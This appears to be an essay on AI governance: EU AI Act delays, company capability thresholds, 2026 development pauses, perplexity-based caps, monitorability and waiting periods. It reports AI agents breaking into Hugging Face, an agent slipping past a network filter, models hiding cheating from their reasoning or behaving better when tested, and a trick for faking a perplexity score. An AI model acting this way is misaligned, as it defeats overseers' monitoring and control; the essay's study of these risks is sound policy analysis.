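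Employers' explanations for layoffs depend on who is asking. According to the recruitment firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, American employers announced about 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 and blamed AI for about 55,000 of them, or under 5%. In March 2025 New York State began asking companies that give notice of mass layoffs whether automation was a cause, and in the first months none said yes. A company may want to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient but see no benefit in telling a government department. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs every quarter. The bill would produce more data, but if Congress later taxed companies that replaced workers with AI, those companies would have a stronger reason to give some other explanation.

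The United States has already tried to pay workers according to why they lost their jobs. Under a 1962 law, workers could get help if they showed that lower tariffs were the main cause. The test was so strict that officials approved no workers' petitions until 1969. Congress loosened it in 1974, but the government still had to investigate each group of workers. The programme stopped accepting new applications in 2022, when its legal authority lapsed. Workers dismissed because of AI would probably find the cause harder to prove, since nobody counts the tasks that software has taken over the way customs officers count imports.

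A government could avoid the problem by basing the trigger on unemployment itself, whatever the cause. The translators need the same help whoever or whatever replaced them. But Sahm designed her trigger for recessions, and it could miss slower changes. If unemployment rose steadily by 0.4 points a year, it would rise two points in five years without triggering any payments, because it would never be 0.5 points above its low of the previous twelve months.

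The trigger could also miss people who lose good jobs and quickly take worse ones. Suppose AI displaced 50,000 American workers every month and each took three months to find another job. At any time, 150,000 of them would be unemployed, less than 0.1% of the labour force, even though 600,000 people a year would lose their jobs. A trigger for this kind of change would need to compare unemployment with its level several years earlier and track wages and the hiring of young people. Each extra measure would increase the chance of a false alarm, so the first payments should probably be small and grow only if the problem lasts.

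### When the date moves

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets fixed dates for its rules to take effect. Its strictest rules for ordinary businesses concern "high-risk" systems, including AI used to sort job applications or assess borrowers, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Companies that make these systems have to manage risks, check their data, keep records and let people oversee the results. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and lending, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Shortly before the first date, the EU delayed the first group by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

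The main reason was that the technical standards were late. The Act uses broad terms such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and European standards bodies were supposed to turn these into instructions by 2025. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it has met the corresponding duty. Without a standard, a large firm can pay lawyers to interpret the Act, but a company with ten employees would have to guess. Several governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules. Britain's early factory laws had achieved little when nobody was ready to check whether factories complied.

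The delay leaves people with less protection when these systems turn them down for a job or a loan. Data-protection and discrimination laws still cover them, but those laws mostly help after the harm is done, and a rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision. The delay also puts companies that spent money to be ready on time at a disadvantage to those that waited or lobbied for more time.

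A less obvious drawback comes from how the Act treats older systems. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until someone changes their design significantly. Under the original timetable, a company that started selling software for screening job applicants in January 2027 would have had to comply at once. It can now sell the software without meeting those duties and keep the exemption after December 2027, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Developers update most software often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives them a reason to put off improvements that would count as significant.

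In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had proposed something closer to a trigger. The duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than the two dates the EU eventually chose. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, so that companies would know when to be ready. Fixed dates also give the companies that help write the standards less reason to work slowly. But if the standards arrive early, people will wait for protection that companies could already provide. If they are late again, the EU will face the same choice in 2027. Companies that have seen one deadline move at the last moment may not prepare for the next.

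## Capability thresholds for AI

The EU tied its rules for high-risk AI to dates, which it later moved, whereas AI companies have mostly tied their own safety rules to what a model can do. An *if-then commitment* is a developer's promise that if a model can do X, safeguards Y will already be in place. For example, if a model can talk a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer must already have made sure that customers can't get that help and thieves can't copy the model. The "if" half is a *capability threshold*, a stated level of ability at which specified safeguards become necessary. Sceptics can accept such a promise because they doubt it will ever take effect, as with automatic support for displaced workers.

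METR, then called ARC Evals, worked out the idea of capability thresholds for AI in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first policy based on it that September. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, says Anthropic modelled these on the biosafety levels used to determine which laboratories may handle flu and which may handle Ebola. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its own framework in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set their own thresholds. Since January 2026, a California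 law has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. They may rewrite it if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic switched on its third level of safeguards, including filters for dangerous questions and tighter security for the model's weights. It did so because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, though it had not shown that the model could. OpenAI took the same approach in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk without proof that it was one.

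### What Anthropic and OpenAI now promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now argues some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful company that stops alone would fall behind. Anthropic turned some safeguards, including security strong enough to keep out most state hackers, into recommendations for the whole industry, but did not lower any already in place. To compensate, it introduced Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models, and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals.

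OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds, "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" for models that could open new ones.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
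| Latest rules | Version 3.4, July 2026 | April 2025; under revision since August 2026 |
| Duties | Keep existing safeguards, report on overall risk, work towards published goals | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Who decides | The company | The company's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group |
| Outside check | A trust can request outside review and approve the reviewers | Outside experts advise |
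| If rivals are less careful | No promise to pause without a significant lead | May adjust its safeguards |

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and can appoint most of its board. Anthropic gave the trust power over reviews in April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

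*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite, defends the changes. It accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause regardless of what its rivals did, and says that some of the old requirements were distorting safety work. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in any company's safety promises.

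Anthropic's argument about rivals has some force. If it stops for a month and the others continue, they gain a month, and the most powerful model may end up with a developer that cares less about safety. Rodriguez points out that a pause will set a company back further as AI takes over research. If a rival's automated researchers can do four months' work in one, the rival gains four months' work during a month's pause. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals, and a promise is mainly useful when it is hard to keep. The company withdrew the pledge before it had publicly stopped training any model because of it, so nobody knows whether the company would have kept its word. Anthropic did pause some riskier training in the summer of 2026, though no promise required it to.

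OpenAI's clause about rivals allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Rodriguez paraphrases the clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which leaves out several conditions. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make a quiet race to the bottom less likely, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them.

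OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, objects that the sections on safeguards barely mention how sure the company has to be that they work. A company could call a filter sufficient whether it stops 90% or 99.9% of criminals' attempts to get help with an attack. Out of 10,000 attempts, the 90% filter would let 1,000 through, and the 99.9% filter would let ten through.

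### Astra and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

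OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites the break-in and early evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards. The company had paused some *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was also rewriting the framework because models were reaching thresholds that had been mostly hypothetical in 2023.

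OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. The framework allows the release of a Critical model with enough safeguards, and OpenAI had decided that Astra met this condition. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. Rodriguez says the researchers who tested Astra had told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

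A second pause came later that month, when OpenAI stopped training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an incident on 20 September, in which an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

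| Decision | What OpenAI had found | How long it lasted | What let work resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra controls on Astra | Signs that it could hack well-defended systems | 27 days from the first warning to limited release | Tighter controls, and refusal of advanced hacking requests |
| August pauses | The Hugging Face break-in and the early evidence about Astra | Two weeks for training meant for products; until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger safeguards, in OpenAI's judgement |
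| September pause | An agent had got round network controls | No length given in OpenAI's November statement | OpenAI's stated condition was confidence in additional safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The October release did not go ahead | OpenAI had a later model, GPT-6.2, by November |

OpenAI made all four decisions itself. Writing about an earlier model in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Hashim had already complained that the public depends on "a private company grading its own homework". OpenAI did stop work it wanted to do, and its leaders say the September pause hurt its competitive position. But no outsider could have made it stop, or checked whether it had resumed too soon.

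Capability thresholds explain only part of what happened, because the September pause and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra were responses to how models had behaved. A model could be below every threshold for hacking or biology and still do things its users had not authorised. Company rules probably need thresholds for conduct too, such as a limit on how often a model may exceed its instructions before its developer has to stop.

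### When the tests run out

A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. By May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached the 16-hour ceiling of METR's tests. METR can add longer tasks, but this is slow and expensive. It would have to pay for 480 hours of work, or 12 working weeks, to have three experts attempt one 160-hour task. Forty such tasks would take about ten person-years, and models might become too capable for the tasks to measure before the experts had finished.

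Tests of behaviour run into a different problem, because they look for something that should be rare. If a model does nothing harmful in *n* independent runs, its true rate of harmful behaviour could still be as high as about

*3/n*

at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be 1%. A company that ran the model a million times a day would then have 10,000 harmful runs a day. To be confident that the number was below ten a day, it would need 300,000 clean runs.

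That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. Models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better in it, so good results are weaker evidence than they seem.

### A shared threshold

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that does not depend on a list of tasks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, starts from how developers build a language model. In the first stage, called pretraining, they train a *base model* to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, across a vast collection of text and code. Later training makes the model useful, but Pachocki thinks it mostly harnesses intelligence the base model already has.

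*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the *n* tokens that actually come next, then

*perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)*

Suppose the model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. On average, this is equivalent to choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss, which is about 1.04 in the example and would be 0 for a perfect predictor.

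OpenAI calculates its scores on part of its own code that it keeps out of training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that appeared as the scores fell. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, the usual choice.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
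| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

Pachocki worries most about what happens when AI research itself reaches such a point. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before it switched to a model at about 0.76, which began to answer long-standing questions one after another. He thinks the same could happen in deep learning "as soon as 2027", because researchers there have often overlooked simple ideas for years. Better base models would then help people find ways to train still better ones, and he doubts that progress in monitoring would keep up.

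He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until people can better understand and monitor AI, with further limits to follow. On 30 November OpenAI adopted much the same idea in a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed a limit on how capable AI may become relative to people, and a series of capability thresholds, each of which developers could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

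Perplexity has two advantages for this purpose. A falling score is a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test, whereas a test of hacking ability can reveal only that ability. Developers can also forecast it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes predicting the model's final score on the company's internal code from much smaller models, trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. A developer could therefore often tell before a large training run whether the resulting model would cross the limit. This partly answers Rodriguez's objection that capability checkpoints usually come too late, when the dangerous model already exists and someone could steal it.

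It is less clear that the perplexity score explains the abilities. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi notes that almost everything about models was improving at once, so a jump in mathematical ability at a score of 0.76 does not show that reaching that score caused the jump. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. This makes perplexity less useful for forecasting particular dangers, but it also supports Pachocki's view that the next drop in perplexity could bring something unexpected.

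### Why monitorability comes first

OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on *monitorability*, which is how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and why. Its stated reason is that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. Starting with monitorability is also practical, because inspectors need a way to see what a model did before they can check whether it follows instructions or has sabotaged a piece of research.

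The main method today is to read a model's *chain of thought*, the working it writes out before it answers. Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, calls this a lucky accident. With current designs, models have to write out their reasoning to solve difficult problems, and they struggle to leave things out even when told to. Korbak, who works at OpenAI, warns that this could end if the writing drifts away from readable English, if training directly or indirectly rewards reasoning that looks harmless, or if new designs reason in internal numbers that nobody can read. Astra may already be better at leaving things out. According to Rodriguez, it wrote down far less of its reasoning when told that people were reading.

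Engineers can measure monitorability by getting a model to misbehave in known ways and counting how often a monitor detects it. A standard would also need to cover false alarms. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, of which ten are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful tasks but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Staff would receive about 1,000 alerts a day, of which nine would be real, and they might soon stop reading the alerts carefully.

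A developer under pressure to pass could also make the measurement unreliable. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a model that cheated on programming tasks and penalised it when its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but often stopped mentioning it there, so its reasoning would have looked better on a quick inspection while being less useful for detecting cheating. A monitorability standard would therefore have to restrict how developers train the chain of thought, as well as set a score that monitors must reach.

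Monitorability could help people catch a model that is deceiving its developer, but it would do less to prevent misuse. A company that could read all of a model's reasoning might still use the model to attack a rival or sell it to someone who would.

### What the score leaves out

Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses in his measure, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces. The most serious is that a model can become much more capable without its score changing. Giving it more time to reason helps it solve harder problems but doesn't improve the base model's predictions. thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Yet METR's time horizon rose from a few minutes for GPT-4 to more than two hours for GPT-5, which came before GPT-5.2. A cap set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have permitted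 most of what followed until late 2025.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. The study used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, to compare 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with equally good base models and by 13.3 points a year among the best open models overall, so a cap would have left about 52% of the rate of improvement (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If growth in METR's time horizon slowed by the same proportion, its doubling time would go from four months to nearly eight, and it would grow 1.7-fold during a six-month review instead of 2.8-fold.

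That would be a useful slowdown, but developers under a cap would put more money and talent into methods it did not restrict. Ivanov is unsure that the result would carry over to the leading companies' private models, especially under a cap. The 52% therefore better describes what happened without a cap than what would happen under one.

Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. One company's software might split a line of code into ten tokens and another's into eight. If the first model averages 0.8 per token and the second averages 1.0, both total 8 and have predicted the line equally well, but the second appears worse. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing the total by the amount of text instead, a measure called bits per byte. This would fix the problem with tokens, but companies would still need to use the same test data, because a model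 trained mostly on code will do better on code than an equally capable model trained mostly on novels.

Microsoft showed that developers can compare models by scoring its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's data. The result was 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to use the data, and its model already split text the same way as OpenAI's. Outsiders without access to the data cannot check OpenAI's scores. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the data are a fixed snapshot of company code. If OpenAI published them, other developers' models might learn them during training, which would make the scores meaningless. An independent body could hold secret test data and run every company's model on them.

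Even then, a company under a cap would have a reason to make its model look worse. Ivanov observes that a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other. A less obvious trick would be to take a model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 and replace its output with random tokens a tenth of the time. Every correct token would keep about nine tenths of its probability, so the score would rise by

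*−ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11*

to about 0.81. On OpenAI's scale, that would take the model from the edge of the range where Pachocki expects new abilities to a score worse than those at which the cybersecurity and mathematical ones appeared. An engineer could remove the randomness after the inspection. The body running the tests would need to examine the model and its training records, since a score on its own would be easy to fake.

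Nobody knows the best possible score either, because some of any text is unpredictable. Suppose the lowest achievable log-perplexity on OpenAI's code is 0.60. Going from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.70 to 0.62 would remove four fifths of what was left. The same drop in log-perplexity could therefore represent very different gains, and the most important gains might look small.

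PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. This limitation matters less for a safety limit, since a model can be dangerous without being reliably accurate.

OpenAI has proposed a measure but not a first limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, but *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that he does not specify how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the statement by Altman and Brockman doesn't name anyone to check that companies comply or any penalty if they do not. Altman hopes that discussing perplexity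 will further the White House accord that six companies signed in September, but the accord has no legal force. Anthropic has not published comparable scores, and thezvi thinks it may have trouble doing so until the restrictions that followed its public share sale end on 14 December.

Choosing the number will be hard because companies are at different levels. At 0.70, Microsoft could keep improving its base model for some time before reaching the cap, while a company already close to 0.70 would soon have to stop and let its rivals catch up. The leader would want a lower number or stronger guarantees that nobody would cheat, and the others would have more reason to sign. If Pachocki is right about 2027, the companies have much less time to settle this than British scientists had before anyone could grow an embryo for 14 days.

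## Waiting periods and other limits on speed

A *waiting period* is a minimum time that must pass between two steps of development. Companies that cannot agree on a capability limit may find it easier to agree on a number of days. Inspectors still need to know which models the waiting period covers, but they can check most other aspects of compliance with a calendar and the company's records. Warnock intended the 14-day limit on embryo research to be checked in a similar way.

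### From a pause to a slower pace

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, an American nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The signatories wanted developers to spend the time writing shared safety rules, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers would not stop. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. No leading developer agreed to stop, and no government imposed a moratorium.

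In 2026 people in the industry began asking for something similar. Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, as Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* reports. A staff letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a large group of poorly controlled systems might do.

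Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, shared limits for companies in democratic countries, and eventually an agreement with China. He wanted developers to use the extra time to fix weak monitoring, improve alignment, learn to see what happens inside models, and build better tests. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he preferred checkpoints tied to capability over an open-ended pause.

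Sam Altman and Musk both backed Amodei. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research itself was unlikely to slow down, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of a new model, but it would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company can use a model to build the next one without selling it.

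### Amodei's proposals for law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for regulating companies at or near the frontier. The fullest summary is in a Japanese report by Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess a new frontier model when they start training it, start using it internally and release it, and disclose serious incidents |
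| Testing and audits | Require tests by an agency or licensed outsiders, and let officials block a model that poses unacceptable risks |
| Embedded evaluators | Give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees |
| Speed limit | Impose a wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next generation, and let an agency extend it |
| Capability standards | Let officials block training or deployment if safeguards do not match what a model can do |

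Amodei wants these to be a minimum, so American states could pass stricter rules in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the law.

Anthropic has begun a weaker version of the speed limit. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff may use the model for safety and security research in that period, once the company judges it safe for internal use. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that the 14-day wait is far shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. He calls the shorter wait an experiment and says the company may lengthen it.

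Anthropic also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, and Amodei says no incident prompted the decision. The company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company has moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to safety and security, with more than 100 others to follow. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

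Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The actual loss may be smaller because Anthropic has continued small-scale research, and the training run that starts in January could include ideas that would have come too late for a run starting in November. Moving researchers to other work may slow the company more than the later start date.

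### How much a wait slows things down

Suppose AI speeds up research so much that each generation of models takes half as long to develop as the one before. Four generations take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, or 225 days in all. If developers have to wait *w* days after each generation before starting on the next, *n* generations take

*240 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + n × w*

Without a wait, the total stays below 240 days, however many generations there are. No real process could behave like that for long, but Amodei worries about this kind of runaway acceleration. Adding a wait makes the second part of the formula keep growing and limits the pace to one generation every *w* days.

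A 60-day wait raises the total for four generations from 225 days to 465 and limits the pace to about six generations a year. A 14-day wait raises the total to 281 days and limits the pace to about 26 a year. The 14-day wait adds only 12% to the length of the first generation but nearly doubles that of the fourth, which is much shorter.

This illustration assumes that all work on the next model stops during the wait, but under Amodei's proposal, people and older models could continue that work. Suppose the development times halve because each model does research twice as fast as the last. When developers finish the first model on day 120, its predecessor spends the 60-day wait working on the second and completes half of it. The first model then does the other half in 30 days. The second model is ready on day 210, the third on day 270 and the fourth on day 300. If work had stopped during each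 wait, the fourth would have been ready on day 405.

| Wait | Days until the fourth model may be used for research, if work stops | The same, if older models keep working |
|---|---|---|
| None | 225 | 225 |
| 14 days | 281 | 260 |
| 60 days | 465 | 360 |
| 90 days | 585 | 420 |

The limit on the yearly pace disappears too. If older models do the research and the wait is 60 days, a new model would arrive every 15 days after day 330, and the gaps would keep shrinking. To guarantee no more than six generations a year, a law would have to restrict when a company may start training a successor, regardless of which models did the research.

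Developers could also make each generation a bigger step. If every new model doubled the speed of research, six generations in a year would multiply it by 64. If developers saved up their improvements and quadrupled the speed each time, six generations would multiply it by 4,096. They could also release many small updates, each too small to trigger the waiting period.

The exemption for safety research is sensible but hard to police. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, came out of safety research and later helped make ChatGPT possible. A company could honestly describe similar work as safety research and still end up with a more capable successor.

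Even a wait with these gaps gives people time to examine a model before it helps build another. METR's usual evaluation takes one to two weeks, which would just fit into Anthropic's 14 days. METR's thorough study at Anthropic in the autumn took 11 weeks, so a similar one would fit into 90 days but not 60.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

That study is the best public evidence on how much AI is already speeding up AI research. The test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's staff also examined records of computing power, staffing and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. From all this, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

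Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, AI alone would have raised the pace by about 80%. METR gave little weight to the employees who thought AI made them 12 times as productive, because they had answered informal polls without much thought and because a company speeds up less than its individual workers do.

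The estimate depends a lot on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, which would make the change look bigger. But according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes me less suspicious of the result.

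Companies can also describe the same estimate in different ways. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. Anthropic has since said that it meets its own threshold for dramatic acceleration.

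METR saw no sign that shortages of ideas, data or computing power would stop progress in the next 12 months, though its view of these obstacles changed several times during the study. Anthropic finished its three latest unreleased models between July and October, on average one to two months apart. If each advanced the frontier, a 60-day wait would already last at least as long as the gap between models, and a 14-day wait would take up a quarter to half of that gap.

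### Slowing down now to be able to stop later

Paul Christiano made a more urgent case in the 2026 Hinton Lectures, a series hosted by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he spoke only for himself.

Christiano notes that developers train models by rewarding high scores, and that models learn to pursue those scores, sometimes by cheating or lying. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to hide it. He thinks the agents in the Hugging Face case took almost the same steps that an attempt to take over would involve, except that they did not treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control. He also expects AI to begin automating AI research within a year or two, much as it has begun to automate mathematics, and models to improve much faster as a result.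 Society might then need to stop development before it has the security, institutions and risk management to do so. He therefore thinks developers should probably slow down now and use the time to build all three.

He would put the chance of an AI takeover at about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He says this is a subjective opinion, since there is no good model or set of similar cases to base it on.

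The argument about timing does not depend on that number. Suppose a government needs 18 months to train inspectors, secure data centres and pass laws, and dangerous models are 12 months away at the present pace. If developers halve their pace today, the models arrive in 24 months and the government is ready. If they continue at full speed for nine months and then halve it, the models arrive after 15 months, three months before the government is ready.

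A month of delay may, however, be worth more later, when researchers have more capable models to study and clearer evidence of danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse, for example, suggest that a leading country could save its lead for the fastest part of the transition. This argument seems right for research on models that do not exist yet, but it is a poor reason to put off training inspectors or protecting weights. Both take a long time whatever the models are like, and nobody can count on a later slowdown without a means of enforcing it.

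### Who would bear the cost

Waiting is a disadvantage if rivals carry on. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The American and Chinese governments both reacted badly to Amodei's September essay. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold China back.

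A law would bind every American company at the frontier, including Google. For China, Amodei relies on restricting access to chips and on the American lead, which he says is rarely more than six to 12 months. In the illustration, 60-day waits delay the fourth model by 180 days if all work stops, enough to use up a six-month lead. If work continues with older models, the delay is 75 days. Allowing that work weakens the speed limit, but it also means that a country adopting the limit alone would lose less of its lead. A stricter limit would probably need an agreement with China.

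Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. The waiting period gives officials less power than most of the other principles, because it ends automatically unless an agency extends it. But repeated extensions could turn it into a ban. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly restarting a 60-day clock, and a less careful official could block a harmless AI model the same way. A law could limit the number of extensions or require published reasons for each.

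Le Pogam also thinks that rules written for companies with large legal teams will keep new competitors out. Others have suspected Anthropic's motives since June, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A market leader has reason to want its competitors to stop catching up. The AI researcher Gary Marcus said Anthropic was proposing an option it had no plan to take, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

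Marcus's criticism is weaker now that Anthropic has delayed a model. A waiting period also hurts the leader most, because the company with the newest model has to leave it idle while others catch up. A small company would not have to wait until it reached the frontier. The audits and risk assessments are a bigger worry for competition, since their costs would fall hardest on a company that had just reached it. Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

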